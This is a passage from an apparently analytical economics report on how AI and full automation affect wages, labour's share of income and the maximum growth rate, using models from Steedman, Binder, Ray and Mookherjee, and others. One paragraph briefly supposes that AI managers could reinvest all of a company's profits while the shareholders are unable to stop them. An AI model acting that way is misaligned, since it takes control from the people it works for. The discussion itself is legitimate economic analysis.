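This ceiling resembles the one in Restrepo's model, where the wage tends to the value of the compute that could replace the worker. In Susskind's model, the ceiling keeps falling because owners add advanced capital until its rental rate becomes constant, while its productivity continues to grow. If productivity grows by 5 per cent a year, as in Susskind's simulation, the wage eventually halves about every 14 years. It approaches zero even though total output is growing, and the last workers are displaced from production.

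The gains go to the owners of capital, and traditional capital becomes steadily more valuable because its quantity is fixed, like that of land. Assuming a fixed quantity makes the outlook for workers worse. If owners could also turn savings into traditional capital, and machines already did nearly all the work, quadrupling the productivity of advanced capital with ψ at one half would halve the wage instead of cutting it to a quarter. If traditional capital improved as fast as advanced capital, the wage would stop falling.

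Susskind's split is better for forecasting wages than a split between AI and everything else, because it separates machines by how they affect labour. It is also harder to apply to data. The same server can help one programmer and replace another, so sorting a company's equipment into the two categories requires knowing how the company uses it. Each category is also still a single stock, so a unit of advanced capital in the model can move from any job to any other, whereas real machines are often specialised. A robot arm, for example, can't be reassigned to bookkeeping.

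### Physical action and instructions

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, abandon the division between capital and labour. They argue that all production needs physical action and instructions for carrying it out:

output = F(hardware, software)

Hardware includes machines, computer chips and human muscle. Software includes human thought, computer programs and AI. Inputs within each group can replace one another, but hardware and software are gross complements. If machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking, the formula becomes Solow's function of capital and labour.

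The framework distinguishes mechanisation, in which machines replace muscle, from automation, in which programs replace thought. An example shows why this matters for wages. Suppose hardware, X, consists only of machines, software, S, consists at first only of human thought, and output is 2/(1/X + 1/S), which has an elasticity of substitution of one half:

| Economy | Output | Pay per unit of human thought | Share of income paid for human thought |
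|---|---|---|---|
| 100 machines, 100 units of human thought | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 100 more machines | 133 | 0.89 | 67% |
| AI that adds 100 units of thought | 133 | 0.22 | 17% |

More machines raise the price of human thought by making it scarcer relative to hardware, whereas AI makes thought more plentiful. Growiec and colleagues therefore reject the argument that workers will find new jobs just as they did after the Industrial Revolution. Machines then replaced muscle and raised the demand for thinking, so that experience is not evidence of what will happen when machines do the thinking.

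They estimate that between 1968 and 2019 machines provided a rising share of hardware in the United States, and programs provided a rising share of software. The growth of human skills contributed most to GDP growth, followed by the growth of digital software. These estimates require dividing work into physical and mental parts, which is difficult because most jobs involve both. A surgeon, for example, is paid for steady hands as well as judgement.

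Growiec and colleagues face the old aggregation problem again when they model the future. People can copy AI software at almost no cost, so the amount in use expands until it fills the available chips. Software then grows in proportion to compute, which is part of hardware, so accumulating hardware can drive growth by itself. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same framework, defines K as both mechanical machines and compute, which puts chips and lorries back in one stock. The framework separates thinking from physical work, which models with a single K do not, but it still adds different kinds of machines together.

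*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) defines K more narrowly. In its model, each job has several essential steps, and K includes only programmable machines. A lathe that needs an operator is excluded because it cannot replace the operator. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, labour's share rises towards 100 per cent if machines can do only some of the steps and falls to zero if they can do them all. As an economy moves from partial to full automation, the elasticity of substitution between people and machines (σ) first falls and then rises, so a forecaster should not assume that σ is constant even when K contains only one type of machine.

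### Whether AI is capital, labour or neither

All these models treat AI as an input that somebody owns and directs. A more radical objection is that advanced AI would be neither capital nor labor. A sufficiently capable AI system could decide what to work on, learn a different trade or start a company, which a tool does not do. It could also be copied within minutes, unlike a worker.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in the blog post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* and the discussion below it that economists have one set of intuitions about labour and another about capital, and get incoherent results when they apply either to AI that matches people at everything. For instance, when a human population grows, demand for goods grows along with the number of workers, and larger markets make many products cheaper. Byrnes thinks the same could be true of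 a growing population of AI systems, which could do more and more of the world's work and also create the demand for it.

One commenter objected that people consume things for their own sake, while AI systems would buy things only to earn more. Byrnes replied that an AI system could spend money on an ambitious project, such as curing cancer, just as Jeff Bezos spends money on rockets. The commenter answered that this would matter only if AI systems spent money independently of their owners, because otherwise their profits and losses would belong to the owners.

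Economists in the discussion were divided. Growiec agreed with Byrnes and recommended the hardware-software framework. Another commenter compared AI to human capital, the skills that people acquire through education. A reply to *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* on a second forum argued that economists doubt AI will be able to run businesses by itself, rather than confusing it with inanimate machines. It quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that AI is "some of each" of labour, capital and higher productivity. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so there is now less reason to doubt that AI can act on its own.

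In *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025) propose counting "digital labour" as a third factor of production. They point out that AI can be copied cheaply, improves with use and quickly becomes obsolete. These are good reasons to measure AI separately, but AI can still be capital. Ordinary software can also be copied cheaply, and computers have long become obsolete faster than buildings. Farach and colleagues themselves note that AI receives no wages and that its "compensation" is the return its owner earns.

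### Who receives the income

If someone can own an input, the owner receives what it earns, whatever economists call it. Suppose an economy's income is $100, of which people earn $60 from work, ordinary machines earn $30 and AI earns $10. AI then takes over work that used to earn people $20, and that $20 goes to AI's owners instead. If we count AI as labour, labour's share of income is 70 per cent before and after, even though the share that people earn by working has fallen from 60 to 40 per cent.

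An input's ability to act and learn does not change this, because who gets paid depends on legal rights and the power to enforce them. Enslaved people could think, learn and manage businesses, but the law gave their owners the income. In a related argument about GDP, Byrnes says that food for enslaved people would count as a cost of production, like fuel for a tractor, and would become consumption if the law changed and nothing else did.

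Economists can treat AI as labour in production and as capital in the distribution of income. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) does this with an input called "artificial labour". Artificial labour replaces human workers in the production function, but people can accumulate and own it, and the model counts its earnings as non-labour income.

The accounting argument shows who receives the income from AI, but not how large that income is or what happens to wages. These depend on how easily AI replaces each kind of worker and how much other equipment it needs. The argument also doesn't justify combining AI and lorries into a single measure of capital. Both earn income for their owners, but so does land, which economists have long treated as a separate factor.

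It also assumes that the owners remain in control. If AI systems could legally own property, some income would go to neither workers nor human owners. Even without that change, shareholders might own a company on paper but be unable to stop its AI managers from reinvesting all the profits. The national accounts would still record those profits as capital income, although no person could spend them.

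How much the owner of a trained model earns depends on whether competitors can offer an equally good one. This is also true of AI that runs companies, so even if people keep control of it, a forecaster cannot predict its owner's earnings just by calling it "capital".

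## Full automation with many kinds of machine

If machines do all the work, economists can calculate the rate of profit, relative prices and the fastest possible growth without combining different machines into a single quantity of capital, K. They need only a list of what each industry uses to make its product. The calculation is simpler than for an economy with workers because there is no wage to determine.

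### Prices and profits without labour

In 1985 the economist Ian Steedman gave an example with three industries. He was answering a Marxist argument that profit comes only from employing people and would therefore disappear under full automation. In his economy, production uses up all software and hardware within one period:

| Industry | Software used | Hardware used | Labour used | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
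| Software | 1 | 1 | L | 5 units of software |
| Hardware | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 units of hardware |
| Consumer goods | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 unit of consumer goods |

The three industries together use 5 units of software and 8 of hardware and produce the same amounts, so their net output is one unit of consumer goods for people. L is 1 if writing software still takes a worker and 0 if not.

Let ps and ph be the prices of software and hardware and w the wage, all in units of consumer goods, and let R = 1 + r, where r is the rate of profit. Firms pay wages at the end of the period. Under competition:

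5 × ps = R × (ps + ph) + w × L

8 × ph = R × (3 × ps + 5 × ph)

1 = R × (ps + 2 × ph)

Under full automation L is 0, so the first equation gives ph/ps = (5 − R)/R. The second gives ph/ps = 3R/(8 − 5R). Setting these equal leads to:

2R² − 33R + 40 = 0

One solution, R = 15.18, would make a price negative. The other is R = 1.3173, a rate of profit of 31.73 per cent. The third equation then gives both prices. The calculation does not use a quantity of capital or its marginal product.

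The next table compares this result with two cases in which software still takes a worker:

| Case | Rate of profit | Price of software | Price of hardware | Value of 5 software and 8 hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1, wage of 1 | 0% | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 4.33 |
| L = 1, wage of 0.5 | 13.31% | 0.2256 | 0.3285 | 3.76 |
| L = 0 | 31.73% | 0.1152 | 0.3220 | 3.15 |

The economy uses the same software and hardware in every row. But an economist who measured K by value would find that automating software from the middle row had reduced the capital stock by 16 per cent, even though output was unchanged and profits had doubled.

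An unpaid worker has the same effect on prices as no worker, so the last row would also apply if L were 1 and the wage were zero. *Even If Workers Could Live On Air* (Vienneau, 2014) uses this equivalence to interpret the zero-wage case in Sraffa's theory as an economy in which robots make robots.

### The fastest possible growth

Steedman's economy does not grow, because the owners consume all their profits. Suppose they stop making consumer goods and reinvest everything. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest rate at which all industries can grow together. If firms run the software recipe x times and the hardware recipe y times, and every stock grows by a factor G each period, then:

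5x = G × (x + 3y)

8y = G × (x + 5y)

Eliminating x and y gives the same equation for G as the price equations gave for R, so the economy can grow by at most 31.73 per cent per period. The equations match because, as Vienneau explains, the table of inputs determines the maximum rate of profit, which is also the maximum rate of growth in von Neumann's model.

The table also determines the mix of goods that allows this growth, here 67 units of software for every 100 of hardware. If the owners start with one such bundle, they have 1.3173 bundles a period later. The bundle has the same role as corn in a one-good model, and counting bundles gives a physical measure of K.

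### When the AK model is exact

The AK model described earlier, in which output is proportional to the capital stock, is exact in this economy if the technique stays the same and capital is measured by value. With no wage, a fixed technique fixes both the rate of profit and the price of hardware relative to software, which is 2.80. Relative user costs are therefore fixed, so Hicks's condition holds. Each unit of value that goes into any industry comes out as 1.3173 units, so net output is 0.3173 × K, where K is the value of the capital stock.

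Second, the stocks must be in the right proportions, so that firms can use all of them in every period. The original economy has 62.5 units of software per 100 of hardware, which is slightly too little software for balanced growth. The owners can correct this in one period by leaving 7 per cent of the hardware idle. In that period the value of the stock, at the prices in the last row of the table, rises by 24 per cent instead of the 32 per cent that the AK formula predicts, but the formula is exact from then on.

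If owners consume a constant fraction of their profits, the economy's growth rate is the rate of profit multiplied by the fraction they save. The AK model still works in this case once the mix of industries has adjusted.

The exact version of the AK model no longer holds if something important is in fixed supply. If hardware factories need land, for instance, landowners can charge more as the economy grows. The rate of profit falls, and hardware becomes more expensive relative to goods that need less land. Energy has the same effect if each additional unit is harder to produce. The model also fails when there is technical change. If chips improve faster than buildings, for example, their relative user costs keep changing. Most forecasts of advanced AI include rapid technical change, so the exact model does not apply to them, even under full automation.

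### Choosing a technique at a zero wage

Full automation can itself change which technique is cheapest. Suppose firms can also make 8 units of hardware from 6 units of software and 3 of hardware. When the wage is 0.5, these inputs cost 2.34 and the original ones cost 2.32, so firms don't use the new method. Once software needs no labour, it becomes cheap enough that the new method costs 1.66 and the old one 1.96. Firms switch, and the rate of profit settles at 46.1 per cent instead of 31.7. A forecaster who had estimated A from the technique in use before automation would have underestimated the growth limit.

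For any given wage, competition selects the technique with the highest rate of profit. At a zero wage, each technique earns its maximum rate of profit, so the choice depends only on that rate. Output per worker, which also matters when labour is scarce, no longer affects the choice.

Reswitching therefore cannot affect which technique an economy ends up with under full automation, but it can affect the path. As wages fall, firms may abandon a technique, return to it and abandon it again, and the value of capital may move in unexpected directions each time. (Samuelson's 1966 example has no fully automated end point. Both of its techniques start from labour alone, so the rate of profit rises without limit as the wage approaches zero.)

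### Applying the method to the United States

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, objects to growth models that combine "bulldozers and bridges" into a single dollar total. The essay summarises a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, in which Binder applies von Neumann's method to American input-output tables for 2017, with 398 sectors. The series also uses data on the equipment and buildings that each industry holds, which the studies of reswitching described earlier lacked. For every good, the calculation requires that:

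output = materials used by industry + replacement of worn-out capital + g × stock of the good in use

It then finds the highest growth rate, g, at which all sectors can satisfy this equation together. People consume nothing in this first calculation.

The tables are in dollars, but g does not depend on the prices used in them. If steel cost twice as much, the tables would show twice as many dollars of steel in each car and half as many dollars of ore in each dollar of steel, and the changes would cancel out. The method therefore avoids the problem of adding steel and computers together by value.

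To replace workers, Binder adds two sectors, robots and compute. A robot body costs $30,000 and, because it works around the clock, does the physical work of about four people. A server with eight processors costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and does the thinking of about 130 people. The results, as continuously compounded rates per year, are:

| Cost of replacing labour | Growth rate, plants used as today | Doubling time | Growth rate, plants staffed around the clock | Doubling time |
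|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Central estimate | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Ten times the central estimate | 0.33 | 2.1 years | 0.46 | 1.5 years |

*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Davidson and Hadshar, separately estimates that automated factories using current technology could copy themselves about once a year. Korinek and Suh's single-K model would give a growth rate of 0.40 if people reinvested everything. Both methods imply very fast growth, but their rates differ by more than a third.

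The cost of compute is the least certain input. The server figure depends on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude, so testing a tenfold increase covers only part of the range.

At the maximum growth rate, machinery would rise from 1 to 17 per cent of output and construction from 5 to 20 per cent. Data centres would make up only 0.5 per cent and robot manufacturing 1.4 per cent. Almost all of the capital that limits growth in this economy is therefore ordinary industrial equipment and buildings, which a forecaster who tracked only AI capital would miss.

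Costlier mining and the replacement of fossil fuels lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70 a year, and delays in building and installing capital lower it to 0.59. If people also consume part of the output, as a standard model of saving predicts, growth falls to 0.32 a year, and the economy doubles every 2.2 years.

Combining sectors lowers the rate slightly, because it averages sectors that could grow quickly with those that could not. With free labour and today's use of plants, the rate is 0.61 with 398 sectors and 0.57 with 71. A version with 45 sectors, which uses somewhat different data, gives 0.54. So moderate aggregation causes little error compared with the uncertainty about saving or the cost of compute. But each of the 398 sectors still combines many products, and much of the capital data covers only about 70 broader industries.

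### Getting from today's economy to the fastest-growing one

The United States currently produces too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and metal, to grow at the maximum rate. Binder therefore also models the transition, holding consumption at its present level while the economy reinvests the rest of its output. Electricity output, the slowest of the key sectors to expand, doubles in about four years and again in another two. In an AK model with the same long-run growth rate and full reinvestment, everything would double in 1.3 years. Maintaining consumption explains part of the difference, but the main constraint is the small size of the industries that make capital goods.

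An AK model would also treat the country's roughly $50 trillion of buildings and equipment as available for growth. In the transition model, firms can demolish existing capital and reuse its parts. Even if they recover everything, this saves only a few months, because people are still using most of the stock, and much of the rest, such as housing, is of little use for building factories.

Long plans nevertheless converge on the same mix of industries. According to the turnpike theorem, a planner who wants as much of any product as possible in the distant future should first move to the fastest-growing mix, stay there for most of the period, and switch to the desired product near the end. If technology does not change, the AK model is therefore a better guide to the later years of such an expansion than to the first few.

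### Better techniques

Today's techniques suit an economy with expensive labour. In a fully automated one, firms would no longer need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. They could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine's output decades from now matters little when the economy doubles every year. With these and similar changes, Binder's central estimate of the maximum rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The limits on how far firms could cut the durability of each kind of equipment are weak inputs, because they are an AI model's engineering estimates and aren't based on measurements.

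Older techniques can also raise the maximum growth rate. The rate implied by American tables has more than halved since 1947, a period in which firms replaced workers with machinery. This raised output per worker but also raised the amount of capital needed per unit of output. If robots made labour cheap, some older, more labour-intensive methods of making metals would become profitable again, much as automation made a previously unprofitable method the cheapest in the hardware example above.

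Binder also calculates how far new technology could relax the limit that energy sets on growth. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day, it takes ten days to produce the energy used to build it, and an economy that runs on such panels can't grow by more than a tenth a day. With current panels and a fully electrified economy, the power sector takes 1.6 years to replace itself, and the whole economy can grow at a rate of only 0.48 a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that very light panels designed to last one year could let the energy system double in ten days to a month, even after accounting for delays and the factories that make the panels. This estimate covers only energy, and the longer supply chains needed for robots and chips could make growth slower. The panels also depend on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale.

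### Objections to the growth estimates

One reader of the series thought the production of advanced chips could plausibly be the main bottleneck, because the industry is very complex and slow to expand, and higher spending might not make up for that. But the same reader doubted that it would prevent fairly fast growth. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital needed, but had not studied them in detail and conceded that a larger sector could hide a bottleneck. This is another case of the aggregation problem, because a model that puts simple electronic parts and the most advanced chips in one sector assumes that both can grow at the same rate.

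Another reader asked who would buy the output, since people can only use so many cars. Others answered that growth does not require consumers, because the owners of automated factories could use the output to build more factories, or for an arms race or some vast project. This is possible, but the forecast then depends on what owners want, which input-output tables do not record.

A third objection is that some tasks may always need people. Binder answers that if people must do one task in 20, production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short, because workers can move from all the other tasks to that one. This works only if nearly everyone can learn the remaining task. The AK model would still fail once labour ran short, unless engineers automated the last tasks before then.

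The most general criticism, from a forum post that shares an interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026), is that the analysis shows such growth is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. Binder replies to similar doubts by arguing that competition between firms and countries would make restraint unstable. That may be true, but it is a political judgement and does not follow from the tables.

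Some evidence suggests that input-output projections can work. Binder notes that in 1945 Leontief projected American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But the American economy used much the same production techniques in both years, whereas the new forecasts apply the method to an economy without workers. The new forecasts also predict physical output rather than GDP, so economists cannot compare them directly with forecasts of income.

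### Robot owners and the unemployed

The calculations so far show how much a fully automated economy could produce. D'Orlando (2020), in *Technological Unemployment and the Resurgence of Political Economy*, examines who would receive that output. He argues that Sraffa's approach suits an economy divided between a few robot owners and many unemployed people, because it does not assume that markets set each group's income according to its marginal product. Wages cannot fall below what people need to survive, so if robots cost less than that, nobody will hire people without a subsidy or a legal requirement. Income then depends on public policy and on the relative power of the two classes.

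D'Orlando adapts Sraffa's price equations by replacing workers with robots, which their owners rent to firms:

price = (1 + r) × cost of inputs + robots used × payment per robot

Another version adds workers whom the government requires firms to hire. With n goods, there are n equations of this kind. The n + 1 unknowns are n − 1 relative prices, the rate of profit and the payment per robot, so one of them must be set outside the equations. In Sraffa's original system, that was either the wage or the rate of profit, and D'Orlando likewise expects bargaining power and policy to settle the division of income.

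This is less convincing for the payment per robot, because firms can build robots but not people. If renting out a robot brought in more than its user cost, investors would build more robots until the payment fell to that cost. Once we add an equation for the price of a robot and set the payment equal to the user cost, nothing is left for bargaining to determine, as in Steedman's fully automated economy. Robot owners can earn more than the user cost only if something limits the supply of robots, such as patents or a monopoly over the AI that controls them. The extra income is then economic rent.

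The government can still decide what happens to the profits. In Steedman's example, if it taxes half of all profits and gives the money to the unemployed, they receive half a unit of consumer goods, the same amount the worker earned when the wage was 0.5. The owners' income is also the same as in the economy with a worker, but their after-tax return is 15.9 per cent instead of 13.3 per cent because their capital is worth 3.15 instead of 3.76. The tax leaves prices unchanged because it takes the same proportion of profit in every industry, while a wage raises the cost of software in particular.

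D'Orlando also claims, too strongly, that standard theory can hardly deal with mass technological unemployment. In the models of Korinek and Suh and of Susskind, described earlier, automation can drive wages down to the cost of a machine or towards zero. Those models do not include a minimum wage for survival, but economists could add one without adopting Sraffa's theory. The advantage of Sraffa's equations is that they keep each kind of machine separate.

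They do not explain how much owners reinvest, and D'Orlando takes the quantities produced as given, so his version cannot forecast growth. It also cannot show which policies would last. He points out that people who are no longer needed as workers lose much of the bargaining power they would use to defend a basic income, so they might win one while firms still need them and lose it afterwards.

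## How forecasts of labour's share hold up

In models with a single capital stock, K, labour's share of income usually falls towards zero if machines can eventually do every task. Steedman's example in the previous section gives the same result without K, but it assumes full automation from the start, so it does not show how an economy would get there. A better test of the forecast is an economy with many goods, in which people can still do every job and firms automate only when it is cheaper.

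### Many goods, and robots that make robots

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, study such an economy. It has an unlimited number of consumer goods, each with its own production function. Firms make every good from machinery and a set of jobs, which either people or robots can do. Separate industries produce machinery, robot services and the education that people need to change occupation. Technology never improves. Ray and Mookherjee prove that labour's share still tends to zero under five conditions:

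- Investors can own any number of machines, but each worker has only one body and cannot keep adding skills cheaply.
- Robots could do every job, at some cost.
- Firms can make robots without human labour.
- As people become richer, the proportions in which they divide their spending between goods settle down.
- Some households are patient enough to keep saving.

As households save, machinery becomes more plentiful relative to labour, so wages rise relative to the rental price of machinery. The price of robots also falls relative to wages, because firms can make robots from machinery and other robots. Robots therefore become cheaper than people in one job after another.

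The condition on making robots has an exact form. In Ray and Mookherjee's example, the robot industry combines machinery, k, with work, n:

robot services = 1 ÷ [½ × (1/k) + ½ × (1/n)]

An hour of human labour adds 1 to n, and an hour of robot services adds ν. If machinery is so plentiful that 1/k is negligible, the industry produces 2n, so an hour of robot services yields 2ν new hours. Robots can multiply without people only if 2ν is above 1, so a robot must do more than half as much work per hour as a person. In that case, labour's share tends to zero if households are patient enough. If ν is one half or less, firms never automate and labour's share stays at 50 per cent.

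The estimates of σ below 1 described earlier do not rule this out, because the elasticity between machinery and work in the robot industry is only 0.5. The condition is stricter at lower elasticities, and at 0.2 a robot would have to do at least 84 per cent as much work as a person.

The condition on spending is easier to doubt. Suppose people spread their spending equally over n goods and n grows as they become richer, but robots have taken over production of only the first √n goods. If labour receives 60 per cent of the price of each remaining good, its share of income is 54 per cent with 100 goods and 59 per cent with 10,000. Labour's share rises because spending shifts to new goods faster than robots take over production.

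Ray and Mookherjee think labour is unlikely to escape in this way, because goods that need people become more and more expensive and buyers may turn to cheaper ones. Even if some goods, such as live music or handmade pottery, always need people, labour's share tends to zero as long as buyers respond strongly enough to price. If they don't, labour's share can remain as high as the fraction of spending that goes to those goods. Ray and Mookherjee also cite evidence that people spend more on labour-intensive goods as their incomes rise, which makes this condition the weakest of the five.

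The theorem still involves some aggregation. It assumes one stock of machinery, which moves freely between industries and wears out at the same rate everywhere, and one kind of robot service. In a footnote, Ray and Mookherjee say that this assumption is inessential and that labour's share would also tend to zero with many kinds of machine, provided that firms could make every kind of robot without people. That is plausible, since the previous section calculated prices under full automation for different kinds of machine. But the condition is demanding because it applies to every kind of robot. If care robots always needed parts made by hand, their price would rise with wages, and human carers could keep much of their income.

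### What happens to wages

Pay can rise while labour's share falls, as in the tenfold example at the start of this report. In Ray and Mookherjee's model, wages grow without limit if there are always some jobs in which one more worker is worth far more than one more robot, and if the cost of retraining for those jobs is limited. Otherwise the price of robots sets a ceiling on wages. In the example above, the ceiling is 5.8 times the rental on a unit of machinery if a robot does as much work as a person, and about 110 times if it does only 60 per cent as much.

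Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing production functions. In almost any model, full automation greatly raises output and greatly lowers labour's share, but the wage depends on which effect is larger. Trammell uses population growth as a benchmark, since robots that need the same tools as people are like extra workers. Extra workers do not lower wages if the stock of tools grows in proportion. Wages fall if robots crowd people out of scarce natural resources, or if investors move capital from tools into robots.

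Trammell also criticises Korinek and Suh for the low wage they calculate for a fully automated economy. They keep one parameter of the production function fixed while machines become perfect substitutes for people. Keeping a different parameter fixed would be equally reasonable and could give almost any wage. The forecast that labour's share falls is therefore much better supported than any forecast of the wage.

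### Better machines can lower capital's share

The path towards the end point matters too, and along it more AI can move labour's share in either direction. Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, separate two kinds of progress in a task model where σ is below 1. Machines can take over new tasks, which raises the automated fraction, β. They can also get better at tasks they already do, which raises an index of their productivity, Z. Capital's share of income is then simply:

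capital's share = β ÷ Z

Suppose machines do 80 per cent of tasks and Z is 2, so that capital's share is 40 per cent. If Z doubles, capital's share falls to 20 per cent, because the tasks that machines do become cheap and people spend less on them. (With σ at 0.5, Z doubles when machines do four times as much work for the same money.)

How much labour's share falls when a task is automated depends on how good the new machine is. In this economy labour earns 60 per cent of income for 20 per cent of tasks, or 3 per cent of income for each 1 per cent of tasks. If firms automate another 1 per cent of tasks with machines that are barely cheaper than people, capital gains all of that 3 per cent and its share rises from 40 to 43 per cent. If the new machines are as good as the average existing one, those tasks become much cheaper and capital's share rises only to 40.5 per cent. Labour's share therefore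 falls fastest when new machines are only just good enough to use. If all progress takes this form, output per person grows while wages stay the same.

A cheaper AI model that does the same jobs as its predecessor raises Z and labour's share, while an AI agent that takes over a new job raises β and lowers labour's share. Most new models do some of both, so a forecaster who knows only that the quantity of AI will rise tenfold cannot tell which effect will be larger. Jones and Liu also consider an extreme case in which a tenth of automated tasks, such as those done by computers, become infinitely productive. With σ at 0.5, income per person rises by only 6.5 per cent, and capital's share falls from 40 to 36 per cent.

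The formula adds up the income from each task instead of adding up machines, so it does not need a single measure of capital, K. But it assumes that every machine takes a fixed amount of output to make, which excludes the effects of the rate of profit on prices.

Jones and Liu apply their model to American data for 1947 to 2019 and conclude that automation (β) surged between 2000 and 2010 while the productivity index (Z) fell, which would explain why labour's share and growth were both weak. But they calculate β and Z for each year from just two figures, output per hour and labour's share. With as many unknowns as figures, the model can fit almost any history, so its good fit is not evidence for this explanation.

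### Land, energy and other scarce inputs

Ray and Mookherjee assume that firms can produce everything except people. Korinek and Suh drop this assumption in the extension mentioned earlier, where a resource in fixed supply always receives 10 per cent of income. Even in the "business as usual" scenario, wages then peak after about ten years instead of growing indefinitely. After 25 years, a worker earns no more than a machine. The fixed resource lowers the return on new machines, so owners stop adding them and automation overtakes capital accumulation.

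Because accumulation stops, labour's share does not fall to zero, but it can still become very small. If the resource receives 10 per cent of income and there is one unit of it per worker, Korinek and Suh's formula, with their other parameter values, gives a final labour share of less than a thousandth of 1 per cent. If the resource received 30 per cent of income, the final share would be about 3 per cent.

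The resource's share stays constant only because Korinek and Suh combine it with other inputs in Cobb-Douglas form. Suppose instead that the elasticity of substitution between natural resources and all other inputs is 0.5, and that resources receive 5 per cent of income at first. By the rule for shares given at the start of this report, a hundredfold increase in the other inputs then raises the resource owners' share to 84 per cent. Because natural resources receive a fairly small share of output today, Trammell infers that they only weakly constrain production near current levels. This is reasonable for small changes, but the share could still become very large after a hundredfold expansion of other inputs.

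Korinek and Suh expect chips to be scarce only at first, but chip makers could earn unusually high profits until new factories open. National accounts record those profits, like the income of landowners and energy companies, as non-labour income. Labour's share could therefore fall as forecast even if most of the lost income did not go to the owners of robots.

### Replacement costs, housing and monopoly profits

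Labour's share is usually measured as a share of gross income, which includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Suppose wages are $60, net profits are $25 and replacement costs are $15. Labour receives 60 per cent of gross income and 71 per cent (60/85) of net income, which excludes replacement costs. Firms then buy short-lived AI chips that raise output by $20 a year but cost $20 a year to replace. Labour's gross share falls to 50 per cent, but its net share stays at 71 per cent because wages and net profits haven't changed.

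Jones and Liu's result about stagnant wages is an extreme case of this. In the basic version of their model, machines wear out completely in use and their owners make no profit, so people consume exactly what they earn in wages, and labour's net share is always 100 per cent. When output per person grows but wages do not, all the extra output goes into replacing machines.

Net income that does not go to workers also comes from very different sources. The economist Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that the rise in capital's net share in rich countries since 1948 came entirely from housing. In the rest of the economy, capital's net share fell and then recovered. If rents rise because cities restrict building, labour's share can fall even if machines replace no workers.

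Simcha Barkai (2020) studied American companies outside finance and separated the cost of capital from pure profit, the income left after paying workers their wages and owners of capital their required return. Over about 30 years, the shares of labour and capital both fell, while the share of pure profit rose. This suggests that monopoly power did more to reduce labour's share than the accumulation of machines did.

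Barkai's method can overstate an AI company's pure profit when some of the company's capital goes unmeasured. The method calculates the cost of capital by multiplying the value of the capital stock by a required return, so it depends on the kind of total that the Cambridge critics questioned. Suppose a company has $100 of income after buying materials, pays $60 in wages and has $250 of capital in the statistics. If using capital costs 12 per cent of its value each year, the company's capital costs $30 and its pure profit is $10. But if the statistics miss another $50 of trained models and new procedures, the true cost of capital is $36 and pure profit is only $4. Economists therefore cannot tell how much of an AI company's income is pure profit until they can measure its capital better.

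### Albrecht's supply-and-demand test

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) replies to the forecast in Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* that labour's share will go to zero. It treats capital like any other good, subject to supply and demand. The return that firms will pay falls as machines become plentiful. Savers supply capital only if the return covers depreciation and leaves them 3 to 5 per cent a year for delaying consumption. Accumulation stops when the return falls to that minimum.

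Albrecht describes three scenarios. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is below 1, capital's share stays at about 30 to 40 per cent, as in the past. If σ rises above 1 but the return on capital eventually falls to what savers require, capital's share may climb to 70 per cent and stop there. Labour's share tends to zero only if the return stays above what savers require however many machines exist. Albrecht argues that Trammell and Patel adopt the third scenario without showing why the economy would not stop at the second.

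The CES function supports this objection, because a σ above 1 is not enough on its own to make capital accumulate without limit. Suppose capital's share is one third, today's return is the lowest savers will accept, and σ rises to 1.5 without changing current output or shares. Adding capital would push its return down towards a ninth of today's level, so savers would not add any. For accumulation to continue without limit, machines would also have to become at least nine times as productive for their cost.

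Albrecht's other main argument is less convincing. AI hardware may lose 30 per cent of its value a year because rapid progress makes it obsolete. Adding 3 per cent for waiting gives a required return of 33 per cent, which Albrecht says capital would have to earn forever. But most of this loss occurs because new chips become cheaper, and cheaper chips need to earn less, as the earlier examples of user cost showed. If prices fall by 25 per cent a year, a $100 chip must earn $33 in its first year, but an equally good one bought five years later must earn only $8. Accumulation can continue as long as the value of a chip's work falls more slowly than the price of chips.

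The 33 per cent also applies only to AI hardware. If chips make up a tenth of the capital stock and everything else needs a return of 10 per cent, the average required return is about 12 per cent. Binder's growth rate for a fully automated economy is 56 per cent a year, after replacing worn-out capital. That rate is far higher than the return savers require, though scarce resources could reduce it.

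Albrecht's diagram works only with a single K, because when there are many kinds of machine, the demand curve for capital as a whole need not slope downwards. In the model of perfect substitution described earlier, the wage stays constant, and labour's share falls to zero only if K keeps growing. Albrecht is therefore mistaken in saying that labour becomes worthless if machines are perfect substitutes for it, however much capital exists.

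The essay ends by opposing a tax on capital, on the grounds that savers would save less until their after-tax return recovered, and wages would fall. If savers do behave this way, a tax that raises the rental on capital by 10 per cent lowers wages by about 5 per cent when labour's share is two thirds, and by about 20 per cent when it is one third. The harm does grow as labour's share falls, but Albrecht is wrong that a higher σ in itself makes workers lose more. A higher σ makes the capital stock shrink more, but the fall in wages from a small tax depends only on labour's and capital's shares of income. These figures leave out any of the revenue that the government pays to workers.

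### The American labour share in 2026

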